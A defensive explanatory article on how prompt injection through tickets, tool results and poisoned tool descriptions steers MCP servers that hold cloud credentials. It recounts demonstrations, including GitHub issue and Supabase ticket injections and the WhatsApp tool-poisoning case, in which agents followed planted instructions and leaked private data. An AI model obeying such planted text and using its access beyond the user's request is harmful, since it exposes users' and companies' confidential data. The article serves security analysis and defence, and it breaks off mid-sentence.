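# Model Context Protocol Servers with Cloud Credentials: How Prompt Injection Leads to Tool Misuse, and How to Limit the Damage

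## What an MCP server is and how it comes to hold cloud credentials

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to other software. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs another program to look up an order or read a file. MCP defines the format an AI application uses to find out what such a program offers and to ask it to act. The program is called an MCP server, and the functions it offers are called tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the protocol in November 2024 and has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation. By May 2026, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a paper from the NSA, the US agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity, described it as the de facto standard for communication between AI-driven services. The paper added that adoption had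 outpaced the protocol's security model.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software, when they released a new version of the specification on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a somewhat lower figure of more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a loose measure because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, so counts of actual calls come closer to real use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users triggered 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, though the foundation gives no absolute number. Railway, a cloud hosting company, reported that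 daily MCP users grew more than 500% between July and August, and that deployments and logs were among the most common calls. Some MCP traffic therefore already operates infrastructure, but none of these figures show how many MCP servers hold cloud credentials.

### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application the user works with. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that talks only to that server. The server is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. In an example from the official Model Context Protocol documentation (2026), the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code. It starts one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server for local files.

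The language model is separate from these parts. The host exchanges text with it, and MCP leaves the details of how to do so to whoever builds the host. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the information it needs. This protects privacy but also matters for security, because a server that receives a tool's name and some values usually cannot tell which part of the conversation the model took them from.

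### One tool call from question to answer

The Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example. A harmless call to that service goes through all the same stages as a call to a cloud platform.

Before the user has asked anything, the client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns an entry for a tool named get_weather, with a one-line description (it gets current weather information for a location) and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the parameters, or input values, the tool expects. This schema requires one parameter, the location, as a text string, with a note that it should be a city name or zip code. The host merges the entries from all its servers into one registry and makes it available to the model.

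When a user asks whether it is a good day for a walk in New York, the model has the question and the list of tools in its context, which is all the text it works from when it writes. It picks get_weather and fills in "New York" as the location. This produces a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given parameters. Nothing happens outside the host until the host passes the request through the client to the server. The server then runs its own code and returns "72°F, partly cloudy". The host adds that text to the model's context, and the model answers the user.

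The specification describes tools as "model-controlled". The model selects get_weather for a question about walks based on the tool's description and the conversation, not a rule written by a programmer. The schema does little to limit what the model passes to the tool, because it accepts any string, not just "New York". The result comes back to the model as more text, which can lead to another call. For example, if a travel-booking tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the client should pass the error to the model so that the model can correct the date and try again. A single question from a user may therefore set off several calls, and the user may not have typed any of the parameters.

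### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process on the user's own machine that exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output and typically serves one client. A remote server runs elsewhere, accepts requests over HTTP, and typically serves many clients. MCP began as a way to connect local tools, according to its maintainers' 2026 roadmap, and now runs in production at companies large and small. The July 2026 specification made large remote deployments easier by having every request carry what a server needs to process it, so an operator can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them.

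Where an MCP server runs also affects whose rights it uses on a cloud platform. On a developer's machine, it can use the developer's login. Microsoft's Azure MCP server automatically uses the credentials of any supported login it finds, according to *Authentication and Security for Azure MCP Server*, Glama's copy of the project's documentation. Microsoft intends the local version strictly for developers inside an organisation. A remote server has no logged-in developer whose credentials it can use, so someone has to choose the identity it will act under.

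This question didn't arise with the weather tool because forecasts are public. Suppose a company keeps its files in 12 Azure storage accounts, each a separate store with its own access rules. Its support staff use a language model assistant that reads customer tickets and helps answer them. When an answer depends on a stored document, the assistant calls a remote MCP server with storage tools. The assistant needs to read 1 of the 12 accounts, and the three teams that share the server need 6 between them.

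The company has set its server up much as Microsoft's *Deploy a self-hosted remote Azure MCP Server* recommends. In that guide, the server runs in Azure Container Apps, a service that hosts programs, and offers only storage tools. Access to a file requires two separate checks. The assistant has to prove to the server that it may call the tools (MCP itself leaves this check optional), and the server has to prove to Azure that it may read the storage account. In Microsoft's template, the assistant's permission is named Mcp.Tools.ReadWrite.All, but the server has read-only rights on the storage account, so the assistant can't write files even though it may call every tool.

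### Tokens, identities and roles

The server proves its identity to Azure with an access token, a short-lived digital pass that it attaches to each request. Microsoft calls this a bearer token. The cloud service accepts it from whoever presents it, so a thief who copies one can use it as its owner would until it expires. The damage is limited because each token is issued for a specific service, called its audience, so a token for storage does not open a database. Access tokens also expire soon, with a default lifetime that Microsoft sets at random between 60 and 90 minutes.

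The server must authenticate before it can fetch access tokens. The older way is to store a password or key in the server's configuration, but that secret can leak, and somebody must remember to replace it. A managed identity is an account that Azure gives to a running program so that it can obtain tokens without a stored password. Microsoft's *What are managed identities for Azure resources?* notes that even the customer can't access the credentials. One type of managed identity belongs to a single Azure resource, such as one hosted program, and is deleted with it. The other type exists independently of any resource, and several programs can share it.

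The hosted program requests its tokens from an address that Azure provides inside the hosting environment. Microsoft's *Managed identities in Azure Container Apps* states that such a token represents the application, "and not any specific user of the application". In the invented company, Azure therefore receives the same identity whether the support assistant or another team's program prompted the request. The same page warns that Azure's back-end services cache information for managed identities for around 24 hours. After an administrator changes the access rules, a program may therefore keep receiving a token with outdated permissions until that token expires, so restricting a managed identity can take longer than the usual token lifetime suggests.

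An identity needs a role assignment to access cloud resources. The assignment is a rule that permits the identity to take certain actions on specified resources. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* divides the rule into the identity, the role (a named collection of permissions) and the scope (the resources it covers). From narrowest to broadest, the scope can be a single resource, a resource group, a subscription or a management group, and an assignment at one level also applies to everything below it. The template grants two roles on one named account. Reader gives access to the account's properties, and Storage Blob Data Reader gives access to the files in it.

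When the server asks Azure for a file, it attaches its token. Azure looks up the rules that apply to that storage account and refuses the request if one explicitly denies access. Otherwise, it looks for a role that the token's identity holds there and that includes the requested action, and refuses if it finds none. According to Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server concepts*, a missing or invalid token produces a 401 error, and a valid identity without sufficient permission produces a 403.

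In the invented company, how much the server can read depends on the scope of its role assignments. If only the support assistant used the server, a reading role on 1 account would be enough. Because three teams share it under one managed identity, that identity needs roles on 6. An administrator in a hurry could instead assign the role once for the whole subscription, and if all 12 accounts are in that subscription, the server could read all 12. Azure adds up the roles an identity holds, so adding a narrower assignment later would not reduce this access; somebody would have to remove the broad one.

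### Microsoft's Azure MCP Server

The company's server handles only storage, but the software it runs on can do much more. Azure MCP Server is Microsoft's open-source MCP server for its cloud, and Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026) counted 276 tools across 57 Azure services when the stable version came out on April 10, 2026. They cover setting up cloud resources, deploying software to them, monitoring them and diagnosing faults. The main addition in version 2.0 was support for running the server remotely, as a shared internal service for a team or enterprise. A remote server can act under a managed identity or use the on-behalf-of flow, in which it obtains a token to act with the calling user's rights instead of its own.

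An operator can limit the tools to a few services, as the template does. Unless someone changes the start-up options, Microsoft's server offers the tools for all its services and does not block write operations. In the default mode, the server gives the model one tool per service, with the individual operations grouped under it, so the list may look short even though the same operations are available.

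One of the storage tools returns the properties of a storage account. The account name is optional, and according to Microsoft, the tool returns a list of all accounts if the model leaves the name out. Another tool, which Microsoft marks as destructive, creates a container, a kind of folder for files, in whatever account the model names. The invented company's server could well offer this tool, but a call to it would fail because the server's identity holds only reading roles. The tools a server offers and the actions Azure permits are set in different places, often by different people, and a call changes something in the cloud only if both allow it.

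### Where an outsider comes in

In the weather example, every word the model read came from the user, the operator or a harmless service. The support assistant also reads tickets, which are written by whoever opens them. Tickets are therefore untrusted text, meaning text the model reads that someone other than the user or operator can write. Web pages and tool results are often untrusted too.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads as data, so that the model follows them. The NSA describes the same danger in tool results, which a downstream program may treat as prompts "rather than passive content".

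A component's blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or delete by misusing the component or stealing its credentials. The blast radius of the company's MCP server depends mostly on its role assignments, which may give it access to the files in 1 storage account, 6 or all 12.

A customer who writes a ticket has no login at the company and no token for its cloud, so any access the customer has to the storage accounts is indirect. The model reads the ticket's untrusted text and fills in a parameter for a tool call. The server then executes the call, using a credential that gives it access to the cloud resource.

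## What changes when a model operates the tool instead of a person

Suppose an administrator at the invented company holds the same reading roles as the MCP server on the same 6 storage accounts. To answer a ticket, the administrator runs a command that names an account and a file, then reads the output. The support assistant gets the same file through a tool call. The two operators differ only in what happens before Azure checks the request. Azure applies the same check to both because a role assignment covers an identity, an action and a resource, not the reasons for a request.

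### Choosing the call

Over MCP, the model picks the command and fills in its parameters, as an administrator would otherwise do. This is why the Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled". *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, contrasts this with an ordinary web interface, where a developer's code determines which calls to make.

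The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse tool calls. Its wording is that a "human in the loop" with this power SHOULD always be present. In a standard of this kind, a capitalised SHOULD allows exceptions, while a capitalised MUST binds anyone who wants to conform. The Model Context Protocol overview also states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and under the overview's own rule only capitalised words have the defined force. A host can therefore let a model call tools with nobody watching and still conform.

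The server has firmer duties. It MUST validate all inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and sanitise its outputs. Whoever runs the server can't assume that anyone looked at a call before it arrived. Even when the host asks a person to approve a call, that person is judging one the model composed.

Unlike a typed command, the model's choice can also depend on the conversation history. The NSA gives the example of a travel assistant that might link a request to an earlier email about a holiday or treat it as a new query. An attacker who can add to that history can make an unsafe call more likely. A clean test run therefore gives someone approving a server weaker evidence of safety than it would for a script.

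### Instructions, data and tool descriptions

An administrator reads a ticket in one window and types commands in another, so nothing in the ticket reaches the command line unless the administrator enters it. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the ticket as one sequence of text. The host puts a tool's result into the model's context with everything else, even though MCP messages have separate fields for the tool's name, parameters and result.

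David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. In SQL injection, which looks similar, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and the database executes it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train a model to give them less weight, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

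Tool descriptions add to the same stream of text. An administrator reads a command's help page now and then, and would probably find it odd if the page asked for a copy of unrelated files. A model relies on tool descriptions to choose its next call, so whoever writes one can influence that choice. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, calls this "tool poisoning." The paper also covers a variant in which the attacker alters the tool's schema instead, for example by adding a hidden parameter or a harmful default value.

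The specification tells clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sound advice for the person who decides which servers to connect, but it helps the model less, because the model has to read a tool's description to use it. The invented company gets its storage tools and their descriptions from Microsoft, so it should worry more about tickets than descriptions, at least until somebody connects the assistant to a second server.

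### New tools, other servers and speed

A command line gains new commands when someone installs an update, and an administrator has to learn about a command before using it. An MCP server's list of tools can change while the server is in use. The server can notify the client, the client fetches the new list, and the model can call a new tool in its next answer. The specification forbids the list from differing between connections or changing as a side effect of other requests, but the list may depend on the caller's permissions, so a server can show fewer tools to a caller with fewer rights.

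According to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often gain capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change, and users may never hear of it. The server may therefore have changed considerably since an administrator approved it.

Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how this combines with MCP's support for using several servers at once. According to the NSA, they connected one client to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description steered the client into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user noticing or approving. To hide this, the server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

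Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, a server should not be able to "see into" other servers. The WhatsApp demonstration worked without breaking that rule. The malicious server had no connection to the trusted one, but the model had both in its context, and text from the malicious server influenced a call to the trusted one. An administrator who uses two programs side by side has to move data between them personally.

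It is less clear how much each extra server adds to the risk. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, connected five MCP servers to one AI agent. The article links to another security company's blog for this figure. It gives no rate for a single server, so it can't show how much the other four added.

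A model's speed matters mainly because it removes pauses. The administrator waits for the output of each command, reads it, and may notice a mistake before typing the next one. A model can go straight from a result to another call. Gaire and colleagues warn of runaway loops that repeat tool calls "without meaningful user control", and the Coalition for Secure AI lists "denial of wallet", in which the calls run up a bill. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls, which helps with both problems but would not protect the invented company if a single call were enough to read a confidential file.

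### The confused deputy

Security engineers named part of this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that is led to use them for someone who lacks those rights. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an episode from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, so that it could save statistics on its own use. Tymshare's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

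The parts correspond closely to the invented company's server:

| At Tymshare | At the invented company |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The MCP server |
| The user who runs the compiler | The support assistant, which sends the tool call |
| The file name for the debugging output | The account and file named in the parameters |
| The compiler's permission to write in its home directory | The managed identity's reading roles on 6 accounts |
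| The statistics file, which the compiler needed to write | The 1 account the assistant needs to read |
| The billing file | The other 5 accounts |
| The operating system | Azure |

If the support assistant asks for a file in one of the other 5 accounts, the server requests it and Azure allows the request, because the server uses one identity for all three teams and another team needs that account. The roles only permit reading, so this can disclose data but not destroy it. No component has malfunctioned. Hardy makes the same point about the compiler, whose code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, adding a second team to the MCP server can make the support assistant's calls more dangerous even if nobody changes the assistant.

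Hardy considers having the compiler check file names and finds no rule that works. Users had good reasons to write in other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever one was added. Tymshare instead let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. The on-behalf-of flow gives an MCP server a similar choice. But some of Tymshare's programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. With capabilities, a user who points a program at a file also supplies the right to use it.

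MCP parameters are ordinary names. In the specification, a handle is a string that a server issues so that later calls can refer to the same thing, such as a shopping basket. On a server that authenticates its callers, a handle "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights on every call. MCP therefore has the arrangement Hardy criticised, in which one mechanism identifies the resource and another decides on access.

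The two cases differ in how the request is made. Hardy's user ran the compiler and chose the file name directly, while a customer who writes a ticket has to work through the model. This makes the model a second deputy, in front of the first. The model has no Azure role of its own, but it is allowed to call the server's tools, and an outsider can persuade it in ordinary language, which was impossible with Tymshare's compiler.

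Fixing the server doesn't stop the model from being misled. If the server used the on-behalf-of flow, it would act with the rights of the support employee who asked the question. Azure would then refuse access to any account the employee may not read, but a misled model could still fetch every file the employee may read. Capabilities would have the same limit, since a model that holds two of them can use the wrong one. David C makes a similar distinction between a classical confused deputy, which engineers can mitigate, and a language model, which is "inherently confusable". David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do through safeguards that don't depend on the model, and considering a design without language models where the remaining risk is too high.

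MCP's own documentation uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense. In the security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025), the deputy is an MCP server that stands between clients and an outside service. The service keeps a record of a user's earlier consent, and an attacker's client exploits that consent to gain access. The attack doesn't require a model to misread anything. The guidance requires the server to obtain consent for each client separately, but even when fully applied, this remedy doesn't stop a model from following instructions in a ticket.

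### Old faults and new ones

Some argue that much of what people call MCP risk is ordinary insecure software. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* describes the narrower confused deputy problem as a bug with a "fifty-year lineage", which is about right counting from Tymshare. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise writes that none of the concerns behind the latest changes to MCP's authorisation rules are unique to the protocol.

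If a fixed script replaced the model, three inherited risks would remain. The server could still have a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, which lets an outsider decide where the server sends its own network requests. Its service account could still have too many rights, and it could still accept callers without asking them to prove who they are. Other risks exist only because the operator reads text and acts on it. A misleading tool description has no effect on a script that never reads it, and neither do instructions hidden in a ticket. A new tool also sits unused until a programmer writes a call to it.

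The inherited faults are common in MCP servers. Gorgiev and Sutton (2026), in *Mapping NSA’s MCP guidance to the OWASP MCP Top 10*, report that their company, Equixly, repeatedly found SSRF, command injection and unauthorised file access in popular servers. Equixly sells security tests, so it has an interest in such findings, but the NSA's guidance describes similar problems. The NSA says many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely. It also compares MCP's handling of structured data with well-known risks, notes that overloading a server is not unique to MCP, and cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a testing tool, as an example of old weaknesses resurfacing.

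The NSA nevertheless sees "novel and systemic risks" in systems that use MCP. It names agents that call new tools at run time, components that accept each other's output without verification, and context that leaks or blends between tasks. In its view, nobody can patch these risks one at a time, because a wrong assumption at one stage carries over into the next. It wants changes across the lifecycle, from the protocol's design to long-term monitoring. It finds that security currently depends on the discipline of a system's builders "rather than protocol guarantees".

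Most of the agency's recommendations are conventional. It advises operators to validate parameters, run tools with limited privileges in isolated environments, log every call, patch known flaws and scan the network for unapproved servers. The main exception is its advice to search tool outputs for hidden instructions before another component uses them. It also cautions that security proxies built for MCP are still at an early stage. Operators can follow the conventional advice using known methods, but they have much less to rely on when defending against hidden instructions.

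The Coalition for Secure AI classes 19 of 34 threats as conventional, 8 as known threats that MCP changes or amplifies, and 7 as specific to MCP. The last group includes tool poisoning, but also unapproved servers and lookalike names, which would still be threats if a script replaced the model. It also includes instructions planted in documents and databases, although David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022, two years before MCP appeared. The newest element, prompt injection, thus came with language models. MCP gave those models a common way to reach many tools, and Gaire and colleagues note that an attack that succeeds once can therefore carry over to many implementations.

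Another objection is that people can be deceived too. A convincing ticket might well get a tired administrator to open the wrong file. Companies have long allowed for this by limiting what employees who deal with the public can reach, and David C passes on a rule that applies the same logic to models: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the support assistant would lose access to any file the customer may not see as soon as it read the customer's ticket. The objection therefore supports treating the model as cautiously as a deceivable employee, rather than giving administrator access to a model that reads customers' tickets.

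An administrator who has fallen for a trick can recognise it the next time and warn colleagues, but a model that starts afresh with each ticket will not do so unless somebody changes the system around it. Neither the NSA nor David C reports a side-by-side test that would show whether a model is also easier to fool than a trained person.

### Are only two of ten risks about text?

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, has a beta list of ten risks for MCP. Gorgiev and Sutton wrote in June 2026 that only two of the ten arise from the text an agent reads and obeys: tool poisoning and "intent flow subversion". People have cited this count to support the view that the old faults dominate. In November, Dhamsania attributed it to the NSA's guidance, but the guidance doesn't mention OWASP's MCP list, so Equixly is the only authority for the count.

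OWASP's own descriptions support a more qualified count:

| OWASP category | Part played by text or context the model reads |
|---|---|
| MCP01 Token mismanagement and secret exposure | One route: prompt injection can extract a stored token |
| MCP02 Privilege escalation via scope creep | None described |
| MCP03 Tool poisoning | The fault itself |
| MCP04 Supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | None described |
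| MCP05 Command injection and execution | One route: an agent builds a command from retrieved text |
| MCP06 Prompt injection via contextual payloads | The fault itself |
| MCP07 Insufficient authentication and authorisation | None described |
| MCP08 Lack of audit and telemetry | None described |
| MCP09 Shadow MCP servers | None described |
| MCP10 Context injection and over-sharing | What leaks: context from one task or user reaches another |

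In two categories, the text itself is the fault. In three more, the model's context is the route for the attack or the thing exposed, for a total of five. OWASP's detailed page on prompt injection, *MCP06:2025* (2025), shows further overlap because it lists stolen credentials and escalated privileges as consequences, and these have their own categories elsewhere on the list.

Dhamsania also overstates the problem by writing that the protocol places no built-in constraints on the other eight. A table in the same article shows that MCP gained an authorisation framework in March 2025, which was revised three times afterwards. The framework is optional, which is a weakness, but not the same as having no built-in constraints.

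A count of categories also doesn't measure how often each fault occurs or how much harm it does, and one incident can fall under several categories. If a ticket led the support assistant to read a payroll file in another team's storage account, prompt injection (MCP06) would explain why the model made the call. The call would succeed because the server's identity had gained access to more accounts with each team that joined, which is close to what OWASP means by scope creep (MCP02).

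## Finding which untrusted text can steer a tool call

A ticket can lead the support assistant to a payroll file only if the model writes the names of the storage account and the file into a tool call. Whoever approves the server can trace those names back to the text that could have supplied them, and then to the people who could have written that text.

### How text becomes a parameter

A language model generates a tool call token by token, like any other text. When the call needs a file name, the model usually fills in one that the context contains or suggests. If an employee asks for help with a ticket in which a customer mentions an invoice from March, the model looks for the March invoice. The customer's text has then set a parameter of the tool call, even though the customer wasn't attempting an attack.

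The assistant needs ticket text to influence its tool calls so that it can find the right invoice. Indirect prompt injection takes the same path. A customer writes an instruction into the ticket, or perhaps only a false statement about where the company keeps a document, and the next call changes accordingly. A programmer can't block this by checking the text's form, because a legitimate request and a malicious one may both be ordinary sentences that mention a file.

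David C points out that marking untrusted passages and training the model make such attacks harder but don't rule them out. The model learns from examples to give the operator and the user priority over tool results, and no separate program enforces that priority. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Breaking the Protocol* that the context mixes the outputs of all MCP servers without tracking where each came from, so connecting several servers makes it harder for the model to apply that priority.

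Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, gives an example of the result. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. A user then asks an agent, a model that uses tool calls to carry out tasks, to summarise their inbox. The agent reads the email and forwards internal messages to the attacker as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

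### Listing the sources and the parameters

An operator can begin by listing everything the model reads, including text that few people think of as input, such as file names, error messages and tool descriptions. Beside each source, the operator notes everyone whose words can end up in it, even if someone else puts them there. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a customer's ticket into a question, or saves a customer's attachment in the storage account, the customer is still the author.

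A second list covers the parameters of every tool the server offers, including tools the assistant has no reason to use, because the model could call those too. The list also includes the choice of tool. The operator then marks which sources can affect which parameters.

All the sources share one context, so any of them can affect any value the model fills in. A table with yes-or-no marks would therefore have a yes in every cell. The table for the support assistant instead marks an influence as "needed" if the assistant couldn't do its job without it, and "possible" if the job doesn't require it.

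| Source | Who can write to it | Choice of tool | Storage account | Container and file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The company's administrators | Needed | Needed | Possible |
| Employee's question | Support staff | Needed | Possible | Needed |
| Ticket and attachments | Anyone who can open a ticket | Possible | Possible | Needed |
| Contents of stored files | Staff who can write to the account, and customers whose attachments they save there | Possible | Possible | Possible |
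| Lists of names and error messages from the storage tools | Azure, and whoever names the accounts, containers and files | Possible | Possible | Needed |
| Tool descriptions and schemas | Microsoft, and whoever can change the company's copy of the server | Needed | Possible | Possible |

The ticket row deserves the most attention because outsiders can write tickets directly. Customers must be able to influence the file name for the assistant to find their invoices, so the company can only limit which files the assistant can open by name. Tickets don't need to influence the account name, because the assistant needs only one account. If the company set that name outside the model, every mark in the account column would disappear.

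The model also chooses whether to include a parameter. If it omits the account name and Microsoft's tool returns the full list of accounts, those account names become part of the context.

As the assistant works, more people can influence its tool calls. When the model opens a file, the people who wrote it can affect the next call. The server can read 6 accounts, so these people may include some who write to other teams' accounts and are unknown to the support team. Earlier messages have no row in the table because they repeat text from the other rows. But if the host uses one conversation for several tickets, one customer's text can affect a call about another customer.

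### Content the user asks about

Text written by an outsider most easily reaches the model when a user asks the model about it, as support staff do with every ticket. Two public demonstrations from 2025 used this route.

The first concerns GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a setup in which a user had connected the GitHub MCP server to an account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers placed instructions in an issue on the public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, through the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public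 repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

The outsider needed only the ability to open an issue, because the agent did all the reading and publishing with the user's own GitHub rights. Invariant Labs used repositories it had prepared for the purpose, and heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls the work a proof of concept that doesn't directly exploit a flaw in the server. The tools worked as described, so GitHub could not remove the problem by correcting the server's code, which makes the case more relevant to other servers. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

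The second demonstration resembles the invented company even more closely because the untrusted text was a support ticket. Supabase provides hosted databases, and its MCP server lets a model query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A developer asks the AI code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions, and the model follows them, reading a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and writing the contents into the ticket, where the customer can see them.

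According to Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, three parties in this scenario had different rights. The customer could create a ticket and add messages to it. The human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's AI agent connected as service_role, which could run any query on any table. The ticket would have done little harm if the AI agent had held only the human support agent's rights.

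Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that nobody had reported a customer losing data through MCP. It also wrote that the server does not bypass row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows a user may see, although the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Willison and Pomerium both say that service_role bypasses these rules. On either account, the model could read a table that the customer could not.

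Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The GitHub and Supabase servers each supplied all three. The invented company's server can't write to storage because its identity holds only read-only roles, but the support assistant can still send data out through the customer replies it helps write. If the model put part of a payroll file into a draft, only the employee who sends the reply could stop it from reaching the customer.

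An attack may not require a request from the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which indirect injection could extract data without any user interaction. An operator who lists sources should therefore include text that the host loads automatically, such as new mail.

### Results from other tools

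Tool results also bring in text that nobody asked for. A search for one document may return several others, each with its own author. Maloyan and Namiot measured how well attacks through such text work by running 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers. Four handled files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, respectively, and the fifth was a hostile server they had written. They used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they repeated the attacks with equivalent tools connected to the models without MCP.

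| Where the attacker's text entered | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Content that a server retrieved, such as a document | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server's output, aimed at another server's tools | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server send the model a prompt | No equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP's design amplifies attacks. This is plausible for attacks that cross from one server to another, since the protocol lets every server's output into the same context. It is harder to see why a malicious document succeeded 16.6 percentage points more often through MCP, when the tools did the same work and the attack text was identical. They summarize the amplification as 23–41%, which doesn't match the smallest gap in their own results. They also tested the protocol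 as it stood in December 2024. Supabase instead regards the problem as a property of language models with tools, whatever protocol connects them. Maloyan and Namiot's results without MCP partly support that view, since about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

The 78.3% figure for five connected servers, which Dhamsania credited to Unit 42, comes from the same study. Maloyan and Namiot varied the number of servers, with the attacker always controlling one. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, 72.4% of the attacks also spread to other servers' operations.

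The 78.3% is therefore a result for 2024 models in a setup where the attacker already controls a server, and operators shouldn't use it as the chance that a customer's ticket will steer a current model. The upward trend is more informative. If the invented company connected its assistant to a second server, such as one that searches the web, it would have to add a row to its table for everyone who can write a web page, because those people could then influence the account and file names in calls to the storage server.

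### Tool descriptions supplied by a server

Tool descriptions are in the model's context before the user asks anything. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that most clients accept these descriptions from the server without rigorous checks. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026), the model treats them as trusted context, unlike a ticket or a web page.

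A malicious description can do harm through another server's tools, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, so the operator can't judge a description only by what its own tool can do.

The benchmark MCPTox, which Huang and colleagues summarise, tested malicious descriptions on a larger scale. It used 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers, with 1,312 malicious test cases, and covered 20 models. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at a rate of 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. The low refusal rates suggest that these models rarely recognised the attack and objected, though an attack can also fail without a refusal if the model ignores the malicious description or makes a mistake while following it.

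Huang and colleagues compared seven clients, using four types of attack through tool descriptions. Five of the seven had no static validation, so they passed descriptions to the model without checking them for suspicious content. Outcomes varied between clients even though all but Google's Gemini CLI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that the choice of client matters, but because nearly every client ran the same model, the comparison can't support the researchers' conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model.

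For each server, the operator has to find out who can change its descriptions, which may include people other than the publisher. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. Anyone who gained control of such an address could rewrite the descriptions. Hasan and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues cite, examined 1,899 open-source servers and found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, or about 100. The invented company's main risk here is that an employee installs a lookalike package or an altered copy of Microsoft's server.

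### How often attacks succeed on newer models

The studies of MCP mostly used models that are now one or two years old. More recent figures come from the model developers' own reports. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests in attacking AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers helped create the benchmark.

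Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its contests, favouring those that worked on several models. It ran them in 37 scenarios that involved coding, tool use or operating a graphical screen. The attacks tried to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying data or sending money. A test of this kind would probably not count a ticket that merely made the assistant open the wrong file. The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

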